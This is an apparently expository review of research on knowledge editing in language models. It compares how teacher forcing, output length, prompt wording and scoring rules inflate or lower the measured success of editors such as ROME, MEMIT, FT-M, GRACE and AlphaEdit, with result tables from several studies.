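Some editors can make many edits at once instead of one at a time. Earlier research had suggested that larger batches reduce the side effects of sequential editing, so Yang and colleagues tested this with the three editors that accept batches. They edited Llama-3-8b with QAEdit questions and varied both the batch size and the total number of edits. On a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, the largest batch was 16 edits for MEND, 80 for FT-M and 1,000 for MEMIT.

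No combination reached 30% reliability after 1,000 edits. MEND scored zero at every batch size after only 100 edits, which the authors attribute to the fact that MEND's hypernetwork was trained on the original weights.

Batching affected the other two editors in opposite ways. MEMIT did best with all the edits in a single batch and got sharply worse as the batches became smaller, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time and got worse as the batches grew. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the two editors combine facts differently. MEMIT computes the change for each fact separately and then merges the changes. FT-M minimises one loss for the whole batch, which can fall even when individual facts are badly learned.

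MEMIT does best when it makes all 1,000 edits in a single batch, which is not really sequential editing. The editor runs once on an undamaged model, and no later edits overwrite the changes. This suits a maintainer who has a complete list of corrections in advance, but not one who receives another list the following month, because the second batch has to be applied to a model that the first has already altered.

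To see what happens between batches, the authors randomly divided 100 QAEdit questions into five batches of 20. They edited Llama-3-8b with MEMIT one batch at a time, and after each batch they re-tested all the batches edited so far. The first batch scored high immediately after its own edit, then fell steeply as more batches were edited. Later batches started lower than the first. Within 100 edits, MEMIT was therefore both losing old edits and becoming less able to make new ones.

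FT-M seems to have only one of these problems. A few months later, several of the same researchers ran a similar test of it with WILD scoring in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). They divided 1,000 zsRE questions into five groups of 200 and edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one group after another. After all the edits, success was 51%, 71%, 76%, 86% and 96%, from the oldest group to the newest. The editor could still install new facts almost perfectly, but each new group overwrote some of the earlier edits.

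They blame the way editing papers had used fine-tuning, which was to train on one fact until the model learned it, then move to the next and never go back. Ordinary fine-tuning passes over the whole dataset several times. When they trained FT-M that way, with everything else unchanged, its reliability on zsRE rose from 75.3% to 99.7%. An editor can therefore score high under WILD, and part of the reason FT-M scored poorly in the 2025 re-test was its training schedule.

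The starting point of 75.3% is far above the 1.3% that FT-M scored on Llama-3-8b in the re-test, which used the same dataset, number of edits and scoring framework. The two papers nearly agree on Mistral-7b, where FT-M scored 46.5% in the first and 41.1% in the second. For Llama-3, however, the second paper used the Instruct version, which Meta trained to follow instructions. That training may make the model much better at giving a short answer and then stopping. The papers don't test this directly, and other settings may also have differed, but the 1.3% score probably reflects the model at least as much as the editor.

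### Limits of the experiments

The original Mistral-7b is a base model, trained to continue text rather than hold a conversation. Even unedited, such a model may keep generating text after its answer, which lowers the editor's WILD score. After 1,000 edits, FT-M and WISE had their highest WILD scores on all three datasets with Llama-2-7b-chat, the only chat model of the three. With just one chat model in the sample, this could be a coincidence.

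All three models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether larger models would keep more of their edits. Yang and colleagues describe their work as proof that the evaluation problem exists, and don't claim to have covered every editor and model. The sample is large enough to show that the problem exists, but it is weaker support for a general success rate such as 38.5%.

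Greedy decoding probably overstates the editors' performance a little. Many applications sample their tokens, so they would sometimes miss an edited fact that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

The study also leaves out methods that work through the prompt, such as IKE or systems that retrieve a stored correction when a question comes in. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these may do better on question answering. Their results apply to editors that store the fact in the model or in an attached memory.

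## Which change in scoring causes the drop

WILD differs from synthetic evaluation in its prompt, decoding, stopping point and metric, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show which of these matters most. To find out, Yang and colleagues changed one setting at a time and kept the others fixed. They again used single edits on Llama-3-8b, 3,000 QAEdit questions and the editors FT-M, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE. (MEND doesn't work with this model's architecture.) They compared decoding, stopping and metric twice, once with the bare question and once with WILD's instruction around it.

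Together the experiments cover eight combinations of settings. The table gives the reliability scores in per cent, with synthetic evaluation in the top row and WILD in the bottom row.

| Prompt | Decoding | End of answer | Metric | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bare | teacher forcing | gold length | match ratio | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| bare | free | gold length | match ratio | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
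| bare | free | gold length | judge | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| bare | free | natural | judge | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| instruction | teacher forcing | gold length | match ratio | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| instruction | free | gold length | match ratio | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| instruction | free | gold length | judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
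| instruction | free | natural | judge | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

### A few extra words in the prompt

The instruction adds only a few words and the letters Q and A. With all other settings the same as in synthetic evaluation, it lowers the match ratio by 5.5 to 7 points for FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and WISE, and by 58.6 points for GRACE. Yang and colleagues note that such instructions usually improve the results of the unedited Llama-3-8b. The edits therefore depend to some extent on the exact question that the editor received.

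Teacher forcing understates this dependence. When the model generates its own answer, still cut to the length of the gold answer, the same instruction lowers the match ratio by 20 points for FT-M, 17.3 for WISE, 14.3 for MEMIT and 11.6 for ROME. FT-M gets every token right on the bare question, but with the instruction the judge rejects a quarter of its answers, even though the judge sees only as many tokens as the gold answer has.

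### Feeding in the answer

With the bare question, replacing teacher forcing with free decoding has a small effect on most editors. FT-M's score does not drop, while GRACE's drops by 0.2 points, ROME's by 1.8 and MEMIT's by 3.6. The exception is WISE, which drops by 14.3 points. With the instruction, the same replacement lowers the score by 7.9 points for ROME, 12.1 for MEMIT, 13.7 for FT-M, 24.6 for WISE and 37.6 for GRACE.

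The effect grows because supplying the correct tokens can help only after the model has made a mistake, and the instruction leads to more mistakes. Subtracting each match ratio from 100 gives the average share of wrong tokens in an answer:

| Editor | Prompt | Wrong under teacher forcing | Wrong in free decoding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | bare | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| FT-M | instruction | 6.3% | 20.0% | 3.2 |
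| ROME | bare | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.2 |
| ROME | instruction | 7.0% | 14.9% | 2.1 |
| MEMIT | bare | 3.5% | 7.1% | 2.0 |
| MEMIT | instruction | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| WISE | bare | 9.2% | 23.5% | 2.6 |
| WISE | instruction | 16.2% | 40.8% | 2.5 |

In these experiments, the edited models produce two to three times as many wrong tokens under free decoding, where they have to continue from their own output, as under teacher forcing. For ROME, MEMIT and WISE, this factor hardly changes with the prompt. The drop in percentage points therefore depends mostly on the number of errors under teacher forcing.

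*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* gives the same explanation and says the gap appears after "aggressive parameter updates". The controlled experiments make only one edit per model, which is a mild update. Models make more errors after long sequences of edits, so feeding in the answer may hide more errors than it does in these experiments. The gap can't keep growing indefinitely, because a model that gets nearly every token wrong under teacher forcing already scores close to zero, and free decoding can't lower its score much further.

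### Partial credit

To compare the metrics, Yang and colleagues let the model write freely, cut its answers to the length of the reference answer, and scored the same answers with both the match ratio and a judge. They had to fix the length because the match ratio compares tokens position by position and has no clear meaning when the model's answer and the reference differ in length.

The judge's scores are lower than or equal to the match ratio for every editor. With the bare question, the largest difference is 6.5 points, for WISE. With the instruction, the difference ranges from 3.3 points for GRACE to 11.0 for WISE, and for ROME, MEMIT and WISE the change of metric lowers scores more than adding the instruction did under teacher forcing. An incomplete name can get partial credit under the match ratio but should get none from the judge. The judge can also accept an answer in different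 words, so these differences probably understate the effect of partial credit alone.

### Text after the answer

The stopping point has by far the largest effect when the question is bare. FT-M falls from 100.0% to 20.2% when the judge reads the model's full output instead of text cut at the gold length. ROME falls from 95.4% to 47.8%, MEMIT from 88.6% to 46.1%, GRACE from 99.2% to 30.1% and WISE from 70.0% to 4.6%.

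The edited models go on writing after they have given the answer. WILD ends the output at a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text token, so the model has several ways to finish, but it often reaches none of them in time. Yang and colleagues sort the surplus text into three kinds and give an example of each:

| Kind | Question | Gold answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics? | Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | the full name, three times in a row |
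| Irrelevance | Who was the first lady nominated member of the Rajya Sabha? | Mary Kom | a statement that Mary Kom was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics |
| Error | When does April Fools' Day end at noon? | April 1st | April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd |

Some of these failures would do more harm than others. Someone who reads Röntgen's name three times still learns who won the prize. The response about Mary Kom gives the expected name but attaches it to an achievement the question didn't ask about. The April Fools' answer could leave the reader with a wrong date.

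The judge's instructions explicitly rule out repetition and contradiction but don't mention irrelevant text. The Mary Kom response arguably meets both conditions for a correct answer, since it contains the gold answer and doesn't contradict it. The verdict on such cases therefore depends on GPT-4o-mini's interpretation. Yang and colleagues don't report how often each kind of surplus text occurred, so their results don't show how much of FT-M's loss of almost 80 points comes from harmless repetition.

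With the instruction, natural stopping lowers scores much less. FT-M loses 22.3 points, ROME 22.7, MEMIT 17.5 and WISE 37.4, while GRACE was already down to 0.3%. The Q and A layout probably helps, because short answers in that format are usually followed by a line break, which is one of WILD's stop signals. Yang and colleagues likewise observe that the instruction helps the models finish, though many responses still fail.

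The instruction therefore has opposite effects on the start and the end of an answer. Given the bare question, FT-M always begins with the right answer but seldom stops after it. Adding the instruction makes it begin with the right answer less often but stop far more reliably. When the output ends naturally, the instruction raises FT-M's score from 20.2% to 52.8%.

### Dividing up the drop

The experiments make it possible to calculate how much of the drop comes from each setting, but the result depends on the order in which the settings change. The next table compares two orders for moving from synthetic evaluation to WILD. In both, decoding changes before the metric, and the metric before the stopping point. The prompt changes before all three in one order and after all three in the other. The figures are losses in percentage points, so a negative number means that the score rose.

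| Editor | When the prompt changes | Prompt | Decoding | Metric | Stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | first | 6.3 | 13.7 | 4.9 | 22.3 | 47.2 |
| FT-M | last | −32.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.8 | 47.2 |
| ROME | first | 5.5 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 22.7 | 42.9 |
| ROME | last | −7.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| MEMIT | first | 5.8 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 17.5 | 43.6 |
| MEMIT | last | −6.8 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 42.5 | 43.6 |
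| GRACE | first | 58.6 | 37.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 99.8 |
| GRACE | last | 30.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 69.1 | 99.8 |
| WISE | first | 7.0 | 24.6 | 11.0 | 37.4 | 80.0 |
| WISE | last | −6.2 | 14.3 | 6.5 | 65.4 | 80.0 |

For FT-M, free decoding accounts for 29% of the drop if the prompt changes first and for none of it if the prompt changes last. Neither figure is more correct than the other, because the settings interact and each order of changes assigns the joint effect of two settings to the one that changes later.

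The metric could also affect how the drop is divided. As the induction argument showed, exact match gives the same result under teacher forcing and greedy decoding at the gold length. If a tester switched to exact match before changing the decoding, the fed-in tokens would account for none of the drop, whatever the prompt. The points listed under decoding in the table would instead be attributed to the metric. Those points exist only because teacher forcing supplies correct tokens and the match ratio counts the correct predictions that follow from them.

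Averaging each setting's contribution over all possible orders is a common way around this problem, but here the average would have to leave some orders out, and the choice of which to leave out would affect the result. Four settings with two options each make sixteen combinations, and several of them make no sense. For example, teacher forcing can't continue past the gold answer, so it can't be combined with natural stopping.

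For every editor except GRACE, though, changing the stopping rule lowers the score more than changing the decoding does on both routes. This affects how much of the drop can be attributed to teacher forcing. The paper's abstract singles out teacher forcing as a key issue, while its introduction names teacher forcing and gold-length truncation as the two largest sources of overestimation. Yang and colleagues connect the two by observing that teacher forcing also fixes the length of the output.

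If teacher forcing includes this leaked length, it is clearly the main cause of the drop. On the route where the instruction is in place from the start, decoding and stopping together account for 68% to 78% of the drop for FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and WISE. If teacher forcing means only the fed-in tokens, its share on that route is 18% to 31%, and it is smaller still on the other route.

A tester can stop feeding in the gold tokens but keep the output at the gold length, as *HoReN* does. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that, with bare questions, this correction alone would leave most of the overestimate. ROME's score would fall only from 98.5% to 96.7%, compared with 55.6% under WILD.

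The exact shares are also less certain than their decimal places imply. Yang and colleagues ran the same editors on a larger set of 10,467 QAEdit questions that the unedited Llama-3-8b had answered wrongly. ROME's WILD score was 69.1% on this set, against 55.6% in the controlled experiments. MEMIT scored 64.9% against 52.9%, and FT-M 56.0% against 52.8%. Each editor's synthetic score was almost the same in both sets. The score on a random sample of 3,000 questions should be within about two points of the score on the larger set, so the differences for ROME and MEMIT are probably not due to chance alone. ROME's drop is 29.6 points on the larger set, compared with 42.9 in the controlled experiments.

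### GRACE and the changed prompt

GRACE loses its entire score in the move to WILD, and in the table of the two routes, the cause seems to depend on when the prompt changes. If the prompt changes last, natural stopping lowers the score by 69.1 points. If it changes first, the prompt lowers the score by 58.6 points and free decoding by another 37.6, so the score is already close to zero before natural stopping is introduced.

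The prompt better explains GRACE's score of zero under WILD. GRACE stores each correction in a codebook and applies it when the model's internal representation of the input is close enough to a stored one. The bare question matches, and the model gives the right answer 99.2% of the time at the gold length. The instruction apparently changes the representation so much that the correction no longer applies. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to GRACE's weak generalization.

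With the instruction, GRACE has a match ratio of 41.2% under teacher forcing but only 3.6% in free decoding, where the judge accepts 0.3% of the answers. The teacher-forced ratio alone could wrongly suggest that the edit works in two cases out of five. The free-decoding results are about what one would expect if the stored corrections had no effect, since GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and the test used questions that the original model had answered wrongly.

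The 41.2% can arise without any edit. Liu and colleagues argue that a model given the first tokens of a name can often predict the rest, whatever the question was. GRACE's score on paraphrased questions from the larger QAEdit set supports this reading. Its match ratio there is 36.6% under synthetic evaluation, close to its score with the instruction, although the wording changed in a different way.

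GRACE therefore distorts any average over the five editors. With the instruction, free decoding lowers the score by an average of 19.2 points if GRACE is included and 14.6 if it is not. GRACE shows the largest effect of feeding in the answer, and its corrections were probably inactive.

### Who is responsible for the surplus text

Someone defending the editors could object to natural stopping. In the Nobel Prize example, the edit's target was "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and the model produced it. The target contained no stop token, so the edit didn't teach the model to stop there. Llama-3-8b is also a base model. On this view, a response that starts with the right answer shows that the edit worked, and any text after it reflects the model or the way the researchers wrote the target.

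The usual editing objectives support the first half of this argument. FT-M's loss covers the tokens of the gold answer and nothing after them. *KLOD* states an equivalent restriction explicitly. It joins the prompt and the target into one sequence. The editor raises the probability of the gold token at positions that predict a target token, and tries to keep the original predictions at earlier positions. Neither group includes the prediction after the last target token, so the objective does not directly constrain whether the model stops unless the target itself ends in a stop token.

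There is less evidence that using base models causes the drop. If it were the main cause, Llama-2-7b-chat should do clearly better under WILD than Llama-3-8b, but it often did worse in the single-edit experiments on the full datasets. ROME scored 58.5% on the chat model and 69.1% on the base model on QAEdit, and 74.1% and 82.0% on zsRE. FT-M scored slightly higher on the chat model on QAEdit (61.1% against 56.0%) but lower on zsRE (56.2% against 70.6%). The two models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a clean test, but chat training evidently doesn't remove the drop.

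The reply to this objection is that users see the whole output. A person who asks when April Fools' Day ends doesn't know that the gold answer has two words, so they can't discard the rest of the sentence. For this reason, Yang and colleagues regard the gold length as information that no tester should use, and name reliable self-termination as a goal for future editing methods. The reply is convincing for false additions but much less so for repetition, which a reader can recognise without knowing the answer. A program could also remove exact repeats before anyone sees them.

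Adding a stop token to every edit target and rerunning the stopping comparison could settle much of this dispute. Under WILD's rules, even a full stop would be enough, so the target would be "Horacio Coppola." instead of "Horacio Coppola". Yang and colleagues don't report such a test.

Some indirect evidence comes from programming. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) studies models that fill in missing code between two given pieces. An output that contains the right code but continues past it fails exact match, so the paper also reports scores after cutting the output to the number of lines in the correct code. This cut raised exact match by 6.3 points for the base model with three billion parameters and by 6.0 points for the one with seven billion. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on examples whose target text ended exactly where the missing code ended. After that, the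 cut added only 0.7 and 0.4 points, because the models had learned to stop by themselves.

Training on exact endings can thus nearly eliminate the penalty for surplus text, at least in that task. But those models learned from many examples, which can teach a model to stop in general, whereas an edit has only one short target. The penalty in Yang and colleagues' experiments was also several times larger. FT-M could probably learn a stop token like any other token of the answer. This may be harder for ROME, because the single vector it writes for the subject would have to produce both the answer and the stop token.

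The old scores wouldn't return even if every model stopped at the right place. The results at the gold length give a rough estimate of what the editors would score in that case. With the bare question, the estimate is 100.0% for FT-M and 95.4% for ROME. With WILD's instruction, it is 78.3% for ROME, 75.1% for FT-M, 70.4% for MEMIT, 48.2% for WISE and 0.3% for GRACE. The true values could be somewhat higher, because cutting answers at the gold length also marks some correct full-sentence answers as wrong.

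## Three scoring rules compared on four datasets

WILD's judge can reject a response that contains the right answer if the model goes on to repeat it or adds something false. Other, more lenient tests of free text let the edited model write a fixed number of tokens and accept the output if the expected answer appears anywhere in it. Under such a rule, free decoding can raise an editor's score.

Sebastian Pohl, Max Ploner and Alan Akbik of Humboldt University in Berlin compared this lenient rule with two others in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, a paper for an August 2025 workshop in Vienna on memorization in language models. All three rules come from existing datasets, and the researchers applied them to the same edited models wherever the dataset allowed it.

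### The three rules

The first rule, which they call argmax, is the teacher-forced match ratio that zsRE uses.

Multiple choice comes from CounterFact, where every record has an old answer and a new one. In an example from *SUIT*, the prompt is "Chrome was developed by", the old answer is "Google" and the edit should change it to "Apple". The tester computes the probability of each complete answer and counts the edit as a success if

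$$P_{\theta'}(y^{\text{new}} \mid x) > P_{\theta'}(y^{\text{old}} \mid x)$$

For neighbouring subjects, which the edit should not change, the old answer must be more probable than the new one. Meng and colleagues introduced this rule with ROME. Fang and colleagues later used it to score AlphaEdit, and *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses it for CounterFact. *Moir* (2026) reports a version of it alongside a teacher-forced match ratio.

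Multiple choice also relies on teacher forcing, because the tester feeds in each answer to compute its probability and the model writes nothing itself. Another reason it is lenient is that the new answer only has to be more probable than one alternative. Suppose the edited model gives the new answer, "Apple", a probability of 2%, the alternative, "Google", 1%, and "Microsoft" 60%. The edit counts as a success, but a user who asked would be told "Microsoft".

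Answer length also affects the comparison, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the old answer is one token with a probability of 10%, and the new one has two tokens with 30% each, the new answer has a probability of only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and ranks below the old one. *Moir* instead compares the average probability per token, which favors the new answer, 30% to 10%.

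The third rule, generate, is the lenient one. The model continues the prompt freely, and the tester searches the text for the expected answer or a listed alternative, such as "UK" or "Britain" for "United Kingdom". The datasets MQuAKE and RippleEdits use this rule. Pohl and colleagues let the models write 20 tokens in their main comparison.

### Editors, models and datasets

The researchers scored four editors and the unedited model. Two of the editors, MEMIT and LoRA, change the model's weights. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices instead of the full weights. The in-context editor leaves the model unchanged and writes the new facts as sentences in front of the question. The context-retriever does the same, but only with the four stored facts that a separate text-matching model selects as closest to the question. They made 16 edits at a time, so the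 in-context editor's prompt contained 16 facts.

The models were GPT-J and the smaller GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Both were old by 2025, and neither had been trained to follow instructions. Pohl and colleagues chose them partly because MEMIT's developers had published settings only for these two. The researchers tuned LoRA's settings for batches of 16, which gave it an advantage over the other editors.

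The comparison used 2,048 records drawn at random from each of four datasets, zsRE, CounterFact, MQuAKE and RippleEdits. Unlike zsRE and CounterFact, MQuAKE tests whether the model can combine edited facts with other knowledge. For example, if an edit makes Keir Starmer the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. RippleEdits, introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024), tests other consequences of an edit. One record assigns the Academy Award for Best Picture to the Wassoulou Empire, and the model should then place the award in Africa.

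Each editor gets one score per dataset and scoring rule. For zsRE and CounterFact, this score apparently combines the questions on reliability, generalization and locality, so it isn't directly comparable with the reliability scores in the WILD experiments.

### Lower on zsRE, higher on CounterFact

These are the results for GPT-J, in per cent. zsRE has no multiple-choice row because its records don't contain a pair of alternative answers.

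| Dataset | Rule | Context-retriever | In-context | MEMIT | LoRA | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | argmax | 73.5 | 76.4 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 27.8 |
| zsRE | generate | 61.9 | 65.6 | 62.9 | 65.3 | 6.6 |
| CounterFact | argmax | 36.5 | 39.1 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| CounterFact | multiple choice | 80.0 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| CounterFact | generate | 50.5 | 51.1 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

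On zsRE, scores fall by 10 to 12 points when the model writes its own answer. MEMIT's drops from 72.7% to 62.9%. On CounterFact, the same change raises every score, and MEMIT's rises the most, from 31.2% to 46.2%.

The induction proof given earlier helps to explain why the direction can differ. It implies that, with greedy decoding, the substring search finds every answer that is fully correct under teacher forcing. Let $f$ be the share of test questions with such answers. Argmax adds some partial credit, $c$, for incomplete answers. Generate gives no partial credit, but it does accept an additional share $m$ of answers that appear in the free text even though at least one teacher-forced prediction was wrong. Assuming that the free text comes from greedy decoding,

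$$\text{generate} - \text{argmax} = (f + m) - (f + c) = m - c$$

For MEMIT on zsRE, the difference is −9.8 points, so MEMIT loses at least that much partial credit. On CounterFact, the difference is +15.0 points, so for at least 15% of the questions, the search found an answer where argmax had not marked the question fully correct.

A one-token answer can't earn partial credit, so its generate score can never be lower than its argmax score. CounterFact's expected answers are often short, like "Rome" or "CBS", so switching from argmax to generate loses little partial credit. The switch can also raise scores more, because CounterFact's prompts are unfinished statements that a model can continue in many ways. If the edited model continues "Chrome was developed by" with "the American company Apple", the argmax score is zero because the first prediction is "the", but generate counts the answer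 as correct, as a reader would.

These gains are consistent with the large drops under WILD, because the substring search ignores any text around the target answer. In the WILD experiments, most editors' scores fell far more when the judge evaluated the full output than when the models had to continue from their own tokens. The substring search therefore doesn't penalise the errors that caused most of that drop. For example, it would accept "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" because the sentence contains "April 1st".

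The zsRE result is close to what the WILD experiments found when they used the bare question and cut the output at the gold length, which excluded surplus text. MEMIT's score there fell by 7.9 points when a judged free answer replaced the teacher-forced match ratio, compared with 9.8 here. The models and questions were different, so the close agreement may be partly luck, but both results suggest that the fed-in answer and partial credit together account for a moderate drop after a small number of edits.

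### MEMIT from first place to last

The choice of rule also changes which editor looks best. On CounterFact, MEMIT scores highest under multiple choice, at 86.6%, more than six points ahead of the context-retriever. It comes last of the four under argmax, behind LoRA, which it beats by almost 18 points under multiple choice. With GPT2-XL, MEMIT also comes first under multiple choice and last under argmax, although its multiple-choice lead is only 1.3 points.

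Pohl and colleagues write that MEMIT is also the worst editor under the generate rule, but LoRA scores slightly lower on both models in their results. MEMIT ranks third, behind the two editors that work through the prompt.

The paper doesn't establish why multiple choice favours MEMIT, but the locality questions may explain it. An editor that puts "Apple" into the prompt may also make the word more probable in answers about other browsers, and under multiple choice this can rank the new answer above the old one. MEMIT doesn't add the new answer to the prompt, so it may avoid some of these errors. Argmax would largely hide this advantage, because GPT-J seldom gives the exact expected answer to CounterFact's questions even before an edit. One could test this explanation with separate scores for the edited facts and their neighbours, but the paper combines them.

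The same bias affects a second experiment, in which the researchers made up to 2,048 edits at once and scored each dataset by its usual rule. On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT still scored 83.3% at the largest batch size, ahead of the context-retriever at 78.1%. Pohl and colleagues caution that the multiple-choice rule may explain this lead. The in-context editor fell to 58.1% because thousands of facts don't fit into the model's context window and the program cuts off the surplus, a problem unrelated to scoring.

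Rankings also change on other datasets. On MQuAKE with GPT2-XL, the in-context editor is ahead of the context-retriever by argmax (33.4% to 31.8%) but far behind it by generate (20.8% to 32.5%). On RippleEdits with GPT-J, LoRA rises from third place by argmax to first by generate. Its score of 53.7% is still just below the unedited model's 54.3%, partly because RippleEdits deliberately includes questions that the unedited model answers correctly.

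### The same problem on a newer model

A similar comparison exists for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *SUIT* scores 1,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100, by multiple choice and by a stricter rule under which every token of the new answer must be the model's top choice. The paper calls the stricter rule "generation-based", although the formula feeds in the gold tokens. By the induction proof, this makes no difference for complete answers. These are reliability scores alone, in per cent:

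| Editor | Multiple choice | Every token the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| SUIT | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.7 | 97.3 |
| FT-L | 93.0 | 9.9 |
| MEMIT | 90.8 | 76.2 |
| NSE | 83.7 | 1.4 |
| ROME | 67.1 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 52.7 | 0.0 |

FT-L scores slightly higher than MEMIT under multiple choice but 66 points lower under the stricter rule. NSE, an editor that updates only selected neurons, drops almost as many points as FT-L from multiple choice to the stricter rule. For at least 82% of edits, NSE made the new answer more probable than the old one, but the model still would not give the new answer.

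The model edited with MEND no longer works. It never produces the new answer, and it scores zero on general language tests. It still scores 52.7% on multiple choice because picking one of two answers at random is right about half the time. A reader who didn't know this could conclude that MEND edits about half the facts successfully.

Multiple choice can also hide the gradual loss of edits. After 1,000 edits, SUIT scored about 90% on paraphrased prompts by either rule. After 5,000, it scored 89.0% by multiple choice but only 58.2% by the stricter rule. So in nearly a third of cases, the edited model gave a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one but would have begun its response with something else.

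Multiple choice can still detect whether an edit has moved the model in the intended direction, even if the new answer isn't yet the most probable one. That may help someone developing an editor, but the score is easy to misread as the share of questions the model now answers correctly.

### Checking the matches by hand

The substring search has the opposite weakness to an exact-match rule, because it can accept text that doesn't answer the question. To measure how often this happens, Pohl and colleagues had the models generate 64 tokens and asked raters to judge, for 200 examples, only whether the first answer in each response was correct.

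In one example, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the expected answer was "Rome". The edited model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament for over 30 years, listed some of his offices, and then began a new paragraph about his birth in Rome. The search counted this as correct, although the output gave Rome as his place of birth, not as where he worked. "Rome" appears more than 40 words into the output, so it would have failed with a limit of 20 tokens.

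Another example, from the instructions to the raters, suggests how editors that work through the prompt could benefit from long outputs. The prompt "Running Mates premieres on" should be completed with "CBS". The model answered "HBO", then made unrelated statements that resemble CounterFact edits, and finally wrote that Running Mates debuted on CBS. If the unrelated statements came from a list of facts in the prompt, the model was continuing that list and eventually repeated the edited fact.

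A plain search can find an answer inside another word. Asked whether Julius Hoffman is still alive, a model wrote that he "was found dead". The expected answer was "no", so the response is correct under the raters' instructions, but the search finds "no" only inside the word "not" near the end of the response.

The opposite error, rejecting a correct response, also occurs. Asked for the main mineral in lithium batteries, a model began its answer with "Lithium". The case-sensitive search for "lithium" missed this word and found a match only later, in "lithium salts". Pohl and colleagues kept the search case-sensitive because they expected that ignoring case would produce more false negatives. But ignoring case can only add matches, so the risk would be more false positives.

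The paper plots both error rates but does not list the values. According to its text, false negatives are rare once the output has at least 10 tokens, and false positives start to increase beyond 30. The main comparison's 20-token limit lies between these values, so most of MEMIT's gain on CounterFact probably comes from real answers that appear after a few introductory words.

Numerical error figures are available only for outputs of 24 tokens. At that length, the search matched the raters' judgments on 88.2% of zsRE responses and 91.7% of CounterFact responses, with MQuAKE and RippleEdits in between. A model judge, Qwen2.5-32B, did as well or slightly better on every dataset, while the smaller Mistral-7B matched the raters' judgments only 62.5% to 75.7% of the time.

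These figures don't measure how reliable the search is on typical outputs. To study the effect of length, the researchers chose 150 of the 200 examples because at least one editor first produced a match in the second half of its 64 tokens. Such cases are a small minority in the full datasets. At 24 tokens, an editor whose first match comes that late has no match yet, so its response can't be a false positive. The agreement of roughly 90% is therefore weak evidence about the false positives that appear in longer text.

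Longer outputs can also change the ranking. On GPT-J, the context-retriever gained on the in-context editor as outputs grew longer. The manual check suggests that much of this gain was spurious, because the retriever's false positives increased faster. Pohl and colleagues suspected that the retriever's text was more varied and so more likely to contain the expected answer by chance. They counted distinct word sequences and found that its text was more varied on most datasets. On MQuAKE it was less varied, but the false positives still favoured the retriever, so the cause remains unclear.

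A tester can avoid late matches by keeping the output short. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses a substring search, but it ignores capitalization and limits the output to the token length of the old or the new answer, whichever is longer. Neither the De Gasperi response nor the Running Mates response would pass under this rule. If "Google" and "Apple" are one token each, the rule would also reject "the American company Apple", because the model could output only one token.

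## Recent editors scored three ways, then questioned

AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit are newer than the editors in Yang and colleagues' re-test, and their developers designed them to keep working over many edits. Xiaojie Gu and five co-authors compared the three in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, which the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026. Three of the six had also worked on UltraEdit, which came last on all three success scores.

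Gu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with facts from zsRE, apparently 1,000, and repeated the scoring on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They left out editors that add memory, such as GRACE and WISE, because they wanted to know whether an edit changes what the model itself has stored.

### Three scores for the same edits

These are the reliability scores, in per cent:

| Model | Editor | Teacher forcing | Exact match, free output | Model judge |
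|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 96.16 | 78.00 | 84.40 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RLEdit | 93.60 | 72.50 | 58.90 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraEdit | 89.88 | 58.50 | 56.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 90.63 | 63.98 | 53.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLEdit | 86.03 | 42.86 | 41.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | UltraEdit | 74.20 | 23.29 | 31.33 |

The editors rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary. On Llama, RLEdit trails AlphaEdit by 2.6 points under teacher forcing, 5.5 on exact match and 25.5 on the judge's scores. The two editors would look nearly equal under teacher forcing alone. RLEdit leads UltraEdit by 14 points on exact match but by only 2.3 on the judge's scores, a difference that could easily be chance with about 1,000 questions.

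All the scores are far above those of ROME and MEMIT under WILD after 1,000 edits, but the comparison is rough. The earlier experiments used other versions of the models, and the unedited Llama already scores 18.1% by exact match and 34.0% with the judge here.

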